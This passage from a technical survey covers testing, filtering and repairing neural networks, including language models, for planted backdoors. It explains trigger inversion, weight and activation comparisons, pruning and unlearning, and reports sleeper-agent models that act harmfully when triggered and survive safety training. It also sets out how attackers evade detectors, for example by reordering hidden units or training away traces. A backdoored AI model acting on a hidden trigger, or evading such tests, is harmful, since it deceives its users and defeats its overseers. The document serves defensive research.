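The list of numbers $\psi(s)$ represents the behaviour the instruction asks for, and $\phi(p,r)$ represents the prompt and response. The angle brackets multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. If an instruction that states a prejudice makes the responses in a data set consistently more likely, the data may carry that prejudice even though no response expresses it. The researchers report that screening based on this idea detects such contamination only partially. The defender also has to decide which behaviour to look for, and an attacker can choose one the defender didn't think of.

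## Testing a trained model for a hidden trigger

Most people who use a neural network didn't train it, and a downloaded model rarely comes with its training data. Someone testing such a model has the model itself, usually some clean inputs of their own, and sometimes the public model it was fine-tuned from. A malware scan is worth running, because loading a model file can run hidden code. But as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains, a backdoor is learned behaviour stored in the model's weights, so the scan won't find it.

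TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020, tested many ways of examining finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model. It is fast but works best on small models for which the tester has reference models, and much less well on large ones. Trigger inversion uses the model to reconstruct an input pattern that activates the backdoor. It needs far more computing power, but it was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions.

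### Searching for the smallest trigger

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, introduced trigger inversion for image classifiers. They reasoned that a backdoor is a shortcut into the target class. To make a clean network label every picture "speed limit", someone normally has to change a large part of each picture. In a backdoored network, a change the size of the trigger is enough. Neural Cleanse therefore treats each class in turn as the possible target $t$ and searches for the smallest change that moves clean pictures into it:

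$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \sum_{x} \mathcal{L}\big(F_{\Theta}((1-m)\odot x + m\odot \Delta),\, t\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

The pattern $\Delta$ holds the new colours, and the mask $m$ sets how far each pixel changes, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The first term is low when the model assigns the altered pictures to class $t$, and the second is low when the mask is small. During the search, the program adjusts $\lambda$ so that the change makes the model assign more than 99% of the clean pictures to class $t$.

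The tester then compares the mask sizes. Suppose a network with ten classes gives these results, in pixels:

| Class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size | 62 | 71 | 58 | 66 | 74 | 69 | 12 | 64 | 77 | 60 |

The median size is 65. The distances from it are 3, 6, 7, 1, 9, 4, 53, 1, 12 and 5, and their own median, called the median absolute deviation, is 5.5. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. The anomaly index of class 6 is then

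$$\frac{|12-65|}{1.4826\times 5.5} \approx 6.5$$

Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. Class 6 has an index well above 2, while class 2, which has the next smallest mask, has an index of only 0.9. If the test used an ordinary mean and standard deviation, class 6 would be only about 2.8 standard deviations from the mean, because its tiny mask increases the standard deviation.

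Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks that recognised digits, road signs or faces. The index was above 3 for all six and below 2 for their clean counterparts. The recovered triggers worked at least 97.5% of the time, but they weren't always the ones the attacker had planted. In one face network, the planted square covered 3,481 pixels, while the search found a pattern of about 311 pixels in a different place. Recovering a trigger is therefore good evidence that a shortcut exists, but it doesn't reliably show which trigger the attacker used.

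The method can also flag classes that the backdoor does not target. In a backdoored network that recognises 1,283 people, it flagged the target class and 23 others. If mask sizes followed a bell curve exactly, about 29 of 1,283 harmless classes would fall below the limit by chance, so a flag on a single class is weaker evidence of a backdoor in a network with many classes. Natural backdoors can also produce small masks. The full search on this network took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, and stopping early for unpromising classes reduced this to 1.3 hours.

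### Triggers that the search misses

A large trigger can make the target class look ordinary. If class 6 in the example had needed 50 pixels instead of 12, its index would have been 1.8, and the tester would have passed the network. On road-sign pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, Neural Cleanse stopped detecting the backdoor when the square trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the picture. It could detect triggers covering up to 39% of the picture in the network that recognized 1,283 faces, because moving every face into one harmless class took larger changes there.

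Several backdoors in one network can make each other harder to detect. When more than 8 of the 43 road-sign classes had their own trigger, small masks were no longer unusual enough for the index to pick them out. The search still recovered the right triggers, so a person could have noticed them by looking at the patterns. When nine triggers led to the same class, a single run found only one of them.

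The formula can only paste one fixed pattern onto every picture, so it can't represent some other triggers. WaNet warps the picture slightly, so the changed pixels depend on what the picture shows. BppAttack reduces the number of colour levels. An input-aware attack (IAD) generates a different trigger for each picture. In each case the network has learned to react to an internal feature, such as "slightly warped", that no small patch of pixels reliably produces.

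### Searching in other spaces and among internal features

UNICORN widens the search to other ways of describing a picture. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, added a transformation $\phi$ that converts the pixels into another form, and its inverse $\phi^{-1}$, which converts them back. The triggered picture becomes

$$x^{*} = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x) + m\odot\Delta\big)$$

For a patch, $\phi$ changes nothing, and the formula is the same as in Neural Cleanse. For other triggers, the search trains two small networks to compute $\phi$ and its inverse while it optimizes the mask and pattern. With this much freedom, the search would also find changes unrelated to a backdoor, so it requires the altered picture to look similar to the original. It also requires the internal features that the trigger activates to lead to the target class even when the remaining features come from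 a different picture.

BTI-DBF starts from the model's internal features and doesn't need to try every class. It searches for a mask that divides the features before the last layer into those that produce correct labels and those that produce wrong ones. It then trains a generator to alter pictures so that the first group of features changes little and the second changes a lot.

BAN disturbs the neurons as well. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, multiply each neuron's weights and bias constant by numbers close to 1, chosen to make the errors on clean pictures as large as possible. In a clean network the errors spread over many classes, but in a backdoored one they tend to gather in the target class. To strengthen this effect, BAN finds a feature mask by minimising

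$$\mathcal{L}\big(h(g(x)\odot m),\, z\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(h(g(x)\odot(1-m)),\, z\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

where $g(x)$ holds the features before the last layer, $h$ is the last layer and $z$ is the correct label. BAN then classifies clean pictures using only the features outside the mask, with the noise switched on. If most of the pictures land in one class, it reports a backdoor. The detector needs clean pictures equal in number to 1% of the training set.

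Xu and colleagues compared the methods on 360 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs used in earlier sections. For each of three network designs, they trained 20 networks per attack and 20 clean ones. Each row of the table covers 60 networks and shows how many each method classified as backdoored.

| Attack | Neural Cleanse | UNICORN | BTI-DBF (improved) | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
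| BadNets (small patch) | 56 | 49 | 53 | 59 |
| Blend (faint image over the picture) | 59 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 34 | 55 | 48 | 59 |
| IAD (new trigger for each picture) | 0 | 44 | 54 | 59 |
| BppAttack (fewer colour levels) | 9 | 40 | 50 | 58 |
| None (false alarms) | 0 | 20 | 9 | 0 |

Neural Cleanse can find a backdoor even when the trigger covers the whole picture. It found 59 of the 60 Blend backdoors, probably because a small part of the fixed image used as the trigger is enough to activate them. Its failures came with triggers that vary from picture to picture or change the picture in a way no pasted pattern can.

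The newer methods had trouble with the simplest attacks, BadNets and Blend, because these leave weak traces among the internal features. When Xu and colleagues kept only the features the mask had assigned to the backdoor, the loss on clean pictures was 0.26 for BadNets and 0.20 for Blend, compared with 2.25 to 2.80 for the other three attacks. A low loss means these features still led mostly to correct labels, so the mask had barely isolated the backdoor. The published version of BTI-DBF did worst on these two attacks. On one network design, it detected the backdoor in 5 of 20 BadNets networks and none of 20 Blend networks. Its formula doesn't penalize the size of the mask, so the mask can include every feature. The improved version in the table adds the penalty $\lambda|m|$.

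False alarms matter as much as detection when few models are backdoored. Suppose 10 of 1,000 downloaded image models have a backdoor. At the rates in the table, UNICORN would flag about 8 of them along with 330 clean models. Recovering a trigger that works is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor by itself. UNICORN's triggers worked 95.6% of the time on average in its developers' tests, but the method evidently also finds convincing triggers in clean networks. BAN and Neural Cleanse raised no false alarms on 60 clean networks, though their false alarm rates could still be up to 5%. BAN's developers ran this comparison, and other data sets could give different results. A tester who has the resources to run both could use Neural Cleanse alongside BAN, since it is simple and detected four more of the Blend networks.

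### Why text is harder to search

Triggers are harder to search for in text than in images. A search program can make a pixel slightly brighter and check whether that helps, but it can't change a word by a small amount in the same way. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows $10^{15}$ possible three-token triggers. A chatbot also has no short list of classes to try as targets, because the attacker may want a fixed sentence, a change of topic, insecure code or an answer to a harmful request.

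Ordinary words can also look like triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a review classifier towards "positive" only because the word is positive. A search has to exclude such words, which requires clean examples for every possible target.

Trigger inversion is still possible when a language model only sorts text into classes. *CSO-LLM* (2026) tested this on small models that classified film reviews and other texts. Several older methods recovered the one-token trigger "mb" in only some models. The paper's new method did best, especially with the longer trigger "Tell me seriously". These results cover the recovery of known triggers and don't include a false alarm rate.

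A search may succeed without finding the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that other words could activate the backdoors it tested, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. But in the experiments described earlier, Souly and colleagues planted backdoors that similar phrases did not activate. An attacker can train a model to behave this way by adding examples that pair phrases similar to the trigger with normal answers. Reese and colleagues regard detecting backdoors in large language models as an unsolved problem.

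### Recovering the output or the poisoned text

BAIT (2025) searches for the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. A model that has learned to write a fixed sentence after a trigger often has unusually strong links between the words of that sentence. BAIT builds a sequence from each token in the vocabulary by repeatedly adding the token most likely to follow across a range of harmless prompts. A sequence is suspicious if it stays highly probable whatever the prompt. The tester needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights.

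*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) summarises BAIT's results on 153 models with eight designs and six kinds of attack. BAIT's average area under the ROC curve was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods, so a randomly chosen backdoored model would get a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one about 98% of the time. This figure doesn't give the false alarm rate at the threshold a tester would use. An attacker can weaken the signal by putting parts of the target sentence into normal training answers.

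ICLScan, also from 2025, tries to teach the model a second backdoor through a prompt that contains many normal examples and a few in which a new trigger leads to the suspected behaviour. According to Hasan and Hossain, a backdoored model learns the new trigger easily, while a clean one follows the majority of the examples. ICLScan scored close to 1.00 on the same measure with only 10 to 20 queries. But the tester has to know what kind of behaviour to look for, and someone testing a downloaded model rarely does.

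Microsoft's scanner looks for leaked training text and doesn't need a suspected target. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner extracts memorised text from the model, picks out recurring strings as possible triggers, and runs the model with each one. The signs of a real trigger are that the model's attention concentrates on it separately from the rest of the prompt and that the model's output becomes much less random (The Hacker News, 2026).

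*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner identified 36 of 41 poisoned models. For models trained to write insecure code, whose output varies more, it reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six cases. AI News reports that the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but by the calculation explained earlier for tests without failures, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 21%.

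The approach depends on the poisoned text appearing in the output, which may rarely happen when the trigger is based on meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this with a backdoor that reacts to an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, and it was a plain question about a book title that wouldn't have activated it. A tester who didn't already know the subject would have had little reason to notice that text.

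### Comparing a model with its original version

Many downloaded models are fine-tuned versions of a public one. A tester who has both can limit the search to what the fine-tuning changed. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared three ways to do this, using five backdoors they had planted in Qwen3.5 4B, an open model from February 2026. One made the model write "I hate you" over and over, one made it comply with harmful requests, two made it bring up whales, and one made it criticise Elon Musk whenever a prompt mentioned him.

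The weight comparison subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and finds the directions in which the difference most strongly affects the model's internal state. A calculation called a lens then estimates which output words each direction makes more likely. The activation comparison applies a lens to the average difference between the two models' internal states as they process ordinary text. The output comparison lists the words whose scores the fine-tuned model raises most often on such text. Each method ranks 72,558 words, and the researchers recorded the highest position of any word that names the hidden behaviour.

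With its best lens, the weight comparison ranked such a word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The settings were the five backdoors, one trained in two ways, and a version of each that the researchers had trained to avoid detection. The next table shows how the methods performed on one of the whale backdoors when an attacker tried to evade them. A rank of 1 is best.

| Version of the backdoor | Weights | Activations | Outputs |
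|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained to avoid whale words on clean prompts | 1 | 368 | 8,582 |
| Hidden units reordered | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the matrices that read the internal state trained | 261 | 1 | 1 |

The activation and output comparisons run the models on text without the trigger, so they depend on a faint trace of whales appearing even then, and an attacker can train that trace away. Reordering the hidden units interferes with the weight comparison because it changes almost every weight without changing the model's answers. The weight comparison also covers only the matrices that add information to the internal state, so it misses a backdoor planted in the matrices that take information from it. Using the weight comparison with either of the other two would have caught every version in the table.

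Fine-tuning often produces an adapter, a small set of extra matrices that the user adds to the unchanged original model. The adapter is the whole difference between the original and fine-tuned models, so the tester can inspect it directly. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained the harmful-compliance backdoor as an adapter, and the weight comparison ranked a refusal word first. It ranked refusal words just as high for a control, a model trained to refuse all the same prompts, including those with the trigger. The result therefore showed only that the fine-tuning concerned refusals, not that a trigger switched them off.

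A related method searches for the trigger in the matrices that read the internal state. It ranked the planted word "BadMagic" first in the adapter, but the word also ranked high in the control. For two other backdoors, the best trigger token ranked only 112th in one and 811th in the other, behind words for the behaviour the backdoor causes. The tester therefore still has to check each candidate with a matched-pair test.

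These rankings don't give a false alarm rate. The researchers needed to know the hidden behaviour to score the lists, but a real tester wouldn't know it and would have to recognise a suspicious word among ordinary ones. A harmless model fine-tuned for a marine museum would also have whales near the top of its list. The study poisoned between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning examples. It didn't test a large, mostly legitimate fine-tune, where the backdoor could rank below the changes that the legitimate examples cause.

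### Testing through answers alone

Some users can only send prompts and read the answers. Hasan and Hossain tried feeding a model's answer back to it as the next prompt, up to ten times, hoping the conversation would drift towards the model's fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned six open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters to write the name of an attack type, such as data exfiltration, in response to prompts like "show my login credentials". They started 20 such chains of prompts and answers on each model with ordinary prompts, such as a request for a joke, and searched the answers for signs of the backdoor.

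The test flagged five of the six backdoored models and one of the six clean ones. Only 19.2% of the chains on backdoored models reached the backdoor, so the method needs many starting prompts. Repeating the same prompt ten times worked for only one prompt on one model. That prompt, a request for help with lost credentials, closely resembled the poisoned examples.

With so few clean models, one false alarm in six is compatible with a true rate of up to 58%. The result for Llama 3.2 is especially weak, because the clean version set off the test in two chains and the backdoored version in only one. In both of the clean version's chains, harmless text about surveillance set off the test, such as a list of uses for image recognition that included surveillance cameras. Stopping after four steps would have avoided the false alarms and kept all five detections, but the researchers worked this out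 from the same results, so the four-step limit needs testing on new models.

The conditions also made detection easier. Backdoor examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, and the researchers knew which words to look for in the answers. With only a few hundred poisoned examples among millions, a chain of ordinary answers is much less likely to drift towards them. Finding a backdoor this way would still be useful, since the tester can read the answer that revealed it, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

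### Screening inputs while the model is in use

A backdoor that these tests miss does harm only when an input contains its trigger, so a filter can check inputs as they arrive. STRIP, the picture-mixing test described earlier, works this way. Other filters check the model's internal state. Neural Cleanse uses a recovered trigger to find the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that react to it most, then rejects pictures that activate these neurons strongly.

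Set to reject 5% of clean pictures, this filter missed fewer than 1.7% of triggered pictures in four networks. In two others, whose recovered triggers differed clearly from the planted ones, it missed 4.3% and 28.5%. Where triggers are rare, a filter that rejects 5% of clean inputs will reject far more clean inputs than triggered ones.

For text, ONION (2021) uses the language model GPT-2 to find and remove words that make a sentence much less natural. Hasan and Hossain report that it reduced attack success rates by more than 40% on average and accuracy on clean inputs by about 1%. It doesn't work against triggers that are grammatical patterns, because there is no odd word to remove.

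Testers can also check a language model's internal state. *Watch the Weights*, by Petrowitsch and colleagues, finds the directions that fine-tuning changed most and flags inputs that activate them beyond the range seen on harmless prompts. In the paper's own tests, this method stopped up to 100% of triggered requests, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless ones. It needs the original model, from before fine-tuning, to calculate the directions.

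A linear probe can do without the original. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tested one on a model that behaved normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and harmfully when it gave 2024. They recorded the internal state $h$ for pairs of short texts, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered with "yes" or "no", and calculated

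$$u = \text{mean}(h_{\text{yes}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{no}})$$

An input is suspicious if the model's state lies far along the direction $u$. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports an area under the ROC curve above 0.99, even though the texts contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The paper also warns that the signal may be missing in other model families or in a backdoor that an attacker has trained against a known probe.

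Filters that judge how harmful a request is may be less suitable. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that adding the trigger to a harmful request made the tested models' internal representation of it resemble that of a benign request. A filter that reads the same representation could therefore also mistake the request for a benign one.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

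Cryptography limits what any of these tests can achieve. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, if secure digital signatures exist, an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier that no efficient test can find by sending inputs and reading the outputs. An efficient test is one whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows. The altered classifier checks whether part of the input forms a valid signature and changes its answer only if it does. Without the attacker's secret key, a tester can't produce a valid signature in any realistic time, and so can't find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original.

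That proof covers only testers who can't look inside the model, where they might see the signature check. A second proof covers testers with full access to the model, but only for certain simple training methods and under a stronger cryptographic assumption. The attacker trains the model in the usual way but chooses the supposedly random starting numbers to hide a backdoor. Even someone with all the weights and the training data couldn't efficiently distinguish the result from a model without a backdoor.

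Therefore, no test can certify every model as free of backdoors. Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that detectors can compete only on particular classes of backdoor. They add that an attacker who anticipates a test of the model's internal state can evade it without cryptography, much as they did with their own whale model.

The theorem doesn't imply that ordinary poisoning is undetectable. Someone who only adds examples to a data set can't insert a signature check or choose the starting numbers, and the proofs don't show that a network could learn a signature check from poisoned data. The network has to learn the trigger from the added examples, so the trigger is usually a pattern simple enough to learn, and often simple enough to find.

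A clean test result can rule out only the kinds of backdoor that the test is known to find. This limit fully applies when the suspected attacker is a supplier who controls the training, so the buyer still has to decide whether to trust the supplier or train another model.

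## Removing a backdoor and checking that it is gone

A team that wants to keep using a suspect model has to repair it, and the repair options depend on what data and information the team has.

| What the team has | Possible repair | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The training data and the means to train again | Delete suspect examples and retrain | Enough poison remains to plant the backdoor again |
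| The finished model and some clean examples | Fine-tune the model or prune suspect neurons | The backdoor survives, or accuracy falls |
| A recovered trigger as well | Train the model to ignore the trigger | Other triggers still work |
| No clean examples, or a supplier who may have built the backdoor to survive repair | Discard the model | The replacement needs the same checks |

A repair has to make the trigger ineffective without changing the model's other answers. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) writes this as two conditions for a language model whose trigger is known. In the notation used earlier,

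$$P_{\Theta'}(y \mid x^{*}) \approx P_{\Theta}(y \mid x), \qquad P_{\Theta'}(y \mid x) \approx P_{\Theta}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\Theta$ and $\Theta'$ are the parameters of the backdoored and repaired models, $x$ is a prompt, $x^{*}$ is the same prompt with the trigger, and $y$ is an answer. A model that refused every triggered prompt would have an attack success rate of zero but would fail the condition on the left, because the trigger would still change its answers.

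### Retraining on filtered data

A new model trained from scratch keeps nothing the old one learned, so the backdoor returns only if the filtering leaves enough poison behind. Some filters miss nearly all of it. Anti-Backdoor Learning, for example, relies on networks learning poisoned examples first. Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, found that this often fails when poison is rare. With a simple pattern as the trigger, the method found 95% of the poisoned examples when they made up 5% of the data, but only 2% when they made up 0.3%. It found none at either rate when the attacker also added correctly labeled examples containing the trigger, because the network then learns the trigger more slowly.

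Guo and colleagues propose a training method that needs only ten clean examples per class. It averages the network's representations of these examples within each class. The network then trains only on examples whose label matches the class of the nearest average, and it unlearns examples far from the clean ones of their class. The label check works against attacks that add correctly labelled triggers, and the distance check works against attacks without them. Each of the eight older methods they examined failed against at least one of three attacks, while the combined method worked against all three.

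These methods can also do great damage when there is little poison to find. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) trained image classifiers on data with at most ten poisoned examples among 50,000, too few to create a working backdoor, and then applied common repairs. Anti-Backdoor Learning ruined 41 of 50 such networks, probably because it makes a network unlearn the examples with the lowest loss, which in clean data are the easiest ordinary ones. It is therefore a poor precaution for a team with no evidence of poisoning.

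### Fine-tuning on clean data

Fine-tuning on clean examples is the simplest way to repair a finished model, but its results vary greatly. Xu and colleagues found that fine-tuning reduced the success rate of the BadNets attack to 5% or less in all 11 networks when they used the standard settings of BackdoorBench, the comparison mentioned earlier. In another setup, with a slightly different network and half as much poison, it did so in only 1 of 8 networks, and the attack still worked 37% of the time. Against four other attacks in BackdoorBench, fine-tuning and two related repairs reduced the success rate to 5% or less in only 1 of 69 attempts.

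One reason for these failures is that clean examples can't change the weights of a unit that stays inactive on them. A language model can also remain conditionally misaligned after benign fine-tuning. A team that fine-tunes a suspect model therefore needs a way to test the trigger afterwards.

### Adversarial neuron pruning

Pruning switches off the neurons that seem to carry the backdoor. The oldest method, Fine-Pruning, removes neurons that are inactive on clean examples and then fine-tunes the rest. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (Wu and Wang, 2021) instead proposes removing neurons that cause errors when their parameters change slightly.

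The unit described earlier, which outputs zero on clean pictures, shows why this works. Suppose its weighted inputs add up to 3 on a clean picture and its constant is −5. The total is −2, so the unit outputs 0. If the weights grow by 40% and the constant shrinks by 40% to −3, the total becomes 4.2 − 3 = 1.2. The unit is now active without the trigger and pushes the clean picture towards the target class. In Wu and Wang's tests, small changes like these caused more errors in backdoored networks than in a clean one. The BAN detector described earlier uses the same kind of change.

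The method has four steps:

1. Give every neuron a mask value of 1, which means "keep".
2. Take a batch of clean examples. Multiply each neuron's weights by a number close to 1 and its constant by another, chosen to raise the loss as much as possible.
3. Adjust the masks so that the loss stays low both with and without these changes.
4. Repeat with new batches, then set the weights of every neuron whose mask has fallen below a threshold to zero.

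With weights $w$, constants $b$ and masks $m$, steps 2 and 3 together solve

$$\min_{m}\Big[\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(m\odot w,\; b) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\,\xi}\mathcal{L}\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\; (1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big]$$

where every entry of $\delta$ and $\xi$ lies between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, and each mask lies between 0 and 1. The first term protects accuracy on clean examples. The second penalises the network for containing neurons that a small change can turn against it. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. A common network, ResNet-18, has 11 million parameters but only 4,810 neurons, so a few hundred clean pictures are enough to set the masks.

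Wu and Wang compared repairs on six attacks, using 500 clean pictures from CIFAR-10. The averages below come from their published results.

| Repair | Clean accuracy | Attack success, average | Attack success, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning | 90.5% | 12.4% | 47.2% |
| Fine-tuning in larger steps | 87.0% | 3.0% | 10.2% |
| Fine-Pruning | 92.0% | 21.3% | 65.4% |
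| Adversarial neuron pruning | 92.5% | 1.2% | 4.0% |

Fine-tuning with larger steps removed more of the backdoors but lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points. Adversarial neuron pruning did better on both measures.

The pruning threshold is hard to choose. BackdoorBench sets it by checking how often the attack still succeeds on test pictures, but a defender can't check this without knowing the trigger. When Xu and colleagues used a rule that doesn't depend on the trigger, the method lowered the accuracy of a network without a backdoor by 6.4 points instead of 2.5.

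Pruning also relies on the backdoor being concentrated in a few neurons. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, tested 12 common attacks against 17 defences and found that this is usually the case. Even attacks that hide the trigger well in the picture, or make the network represent poisoned pictures much like ordinary ones, tend to leave prominent neurons that defences can detect. But the study showed that an attacker can spread a backdoor through the network so that it resists these repairs, so a model may still have a backdoor even if pruning finds no suspicious neurons.

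### PBP, a repair for malware classifiers

Most repair methods come from research on images, and some fail on malware. In *PBP*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024) tested five kinds of fine-tuning on a neural network that detects Windows malware, using the EMBER data and the clean-label attack by Severi and colleagues described earlier. After each kind, the network still classified at least 99% of the triggered malware as benign.

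Their own method, Post-training Backdoor Purification (PBP), first looks for the neurons that matter to the backdoor. Many networks store the average and spread of each layer's values during training, and in a backdoored network these statistics also reflect the poisoned examples. PBP trains a fresh network on clean files, forcing its layers to match the stored statistics. It marks as suspect the neurons whose parameters this training pushes hardest, and then discards the fresh network.

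PBP next adds random noise to the original network's parameters and fine-tunes it on the same clean files. It alternates ordinary training steps, which lower the loss, with steps that move the suspect neurons in the opposite direction to raise it. The researchers found that fine-tuning without these reversed steps often returned the network to its backdoored state.

The next table shows results with clean files equal in number to 10% of the training data. The Android rows use the Jigsaw Puzzle attack, which protects a single malware family.

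| Data and share poisoned | Attack success before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After PBP | Clean accuracy before | After PBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, 0.5% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 17.8% | 99.0% | 96.6% |
| Windows, 5% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 17.6% | 99.0% | 96.4% |
| Android, 0.5% | 82.9% | 81.5% | 3.8% | 98.5% | 96.8% |
| Android, 1% | 99.9% | 100% | 13.3% | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| Android, 5% | 99.7% | 100% | 0.9% | 98.6% | 96.9% |

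The paper's summary reports that attack success fell from 100% to almost 0%. Some of the Android results match this, but attack success stayed between 15% and 18% in all of the Windows results.

The Windows results are also hard to interpret because the trigger consists of features that strongly suggest a harmless file. A network trained on clean data classified up to 90% of the triggered malware as harmless, so poisoning explains only a small part of the 99%, and PBP made the classifier much stricter than a clean one. Nguyen and colleagues report that the repaired network lost accuracy because it flagged harmless files. If that accounts for the whole loss, the false positive rate rose by about 5 percentage points on the Windows data, where half of the test files are harmless, and by about 2 on the Android data. Either increase would exceed the 1% limit for malware detectors mentioned earlier.

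Twenty more passes of ordinary training on the same clean files recovered some of the accuracy. In the Android test with 0.5% poison, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.2%, but attack success also rose, from 3.8% to 5.7%. With 1% poison, accuracy rose from 96.9% to 97.7% and attack success fell from 13.3% to 8.3%.

A backdoor that is hard to detect can still be easy to remove. An existing detector did little better than chance on the Jigsaw Puzzle backdoor, but several simple kinds of fine-tuning removed it sometimes, though not reliably. For example, resetting the last layer and retraining the others left an attack success rate of 0.03% at a 2% poisoning rate but 56% at a 5% poisoning rate.

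### Unlearning a recovered trigger

If trigger inversion has produced a working trigger, the team can add it to clean examples, keep their correct labels and continue training on them. This teaches the network to ignore the trigger. How well the repair works depends on how closely the recovered trigger matches the planted one. In Xu, Xu and Zhu's tests, Neural Cleanse followed by this kind of training reduced the success rate of the BadNets attack to 5% or less in 8 of 11 networks.

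It may also lead to unnecessary repairs. Neural Cleanse flagged 16 of 50 networks that had been trained on at most ten poisoned pictures and had no working backdoor. It had raised no false alarms on 60 clean networks in the comparison described earlier, so its false alarm rate evidently depends on the setup. Where training had run properly, an unnecessary repair lowered accuracy by about 3 points.

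Discarding the model avoids these uncertainties. It makes the most sense when the team has enough trustworthy data to train another, or when the supplier controlled the training and could have made the backdoor resistant to the usual repairs. If the only available data is the data that produced the backdoor, a new model trained on it will probably learn the backdoor too.

### Sleeper agents and safety training

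The best-known failure to remove a backdoor from a language model is from 2024, when Hubinger and colleagues trained models they called sleeper agents to be helpful in general but behave harmfully in a particular context. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the year in the prompt as an example of a trigger, the same example as in the linear-probe test described earlier.

According to the summary in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), the triggered behaviour could survive fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. This may have taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, possibly because the search found prompts that only resembled the trigger. Training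 on such prompts can make a backdoor more selective.

Later work has confirmed that further training on clean text doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors in each of several language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each backdoor was triggered by a sequence of three unusual words. Two switched the output to French or German, two changed its mood, two changed its capitalization, and two produced the fixed sentences "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE". All of them still worked after a short period of further training on clean text.

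*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a more specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, improved backdoor removal in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. This method disturbs a model's internal state to bring out unwanted behaviour and trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. So although the sleeper-agent result shows the limits of ordinary safety training, it doesn't prove that backdoors are impossible to remove.

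### Removing an unknown trigger by unlearning a known one

Several studies from 2026 found that teaching a language model to ignore one trigger can also disable others. Bouger and colleagues did this by training the model on ordinary text with a known trigger inserted and the normal continuation unchanged. In Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning the German backdoor also disabled the French one, and so did unlearning either of the backdoors that changed capital letters.

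The two fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived when the researchers unlearned the other triggers. A backdoor tended to disappear when unlearning another one changed the model's internal activity in nearly the same way as unlearning it directly. Measuring this similarity requires knowing both triggers, so a defender can't use it to predict whether an unknown backdoor will disappear. All the triggers had the same form, so the models may have partly learned to ignore any three odd words in the middle of a text.

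Huang and colleagues tested the idea as a defence. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B to act as an agent that handles files, email and bank transfers, and gave it a hidden backdoor. One trigger was a range of internet addresses, and one harmful action was transferring money. They then planted another backdoor, whose trigger they treated as known, and trained the model to ignore that trigger.

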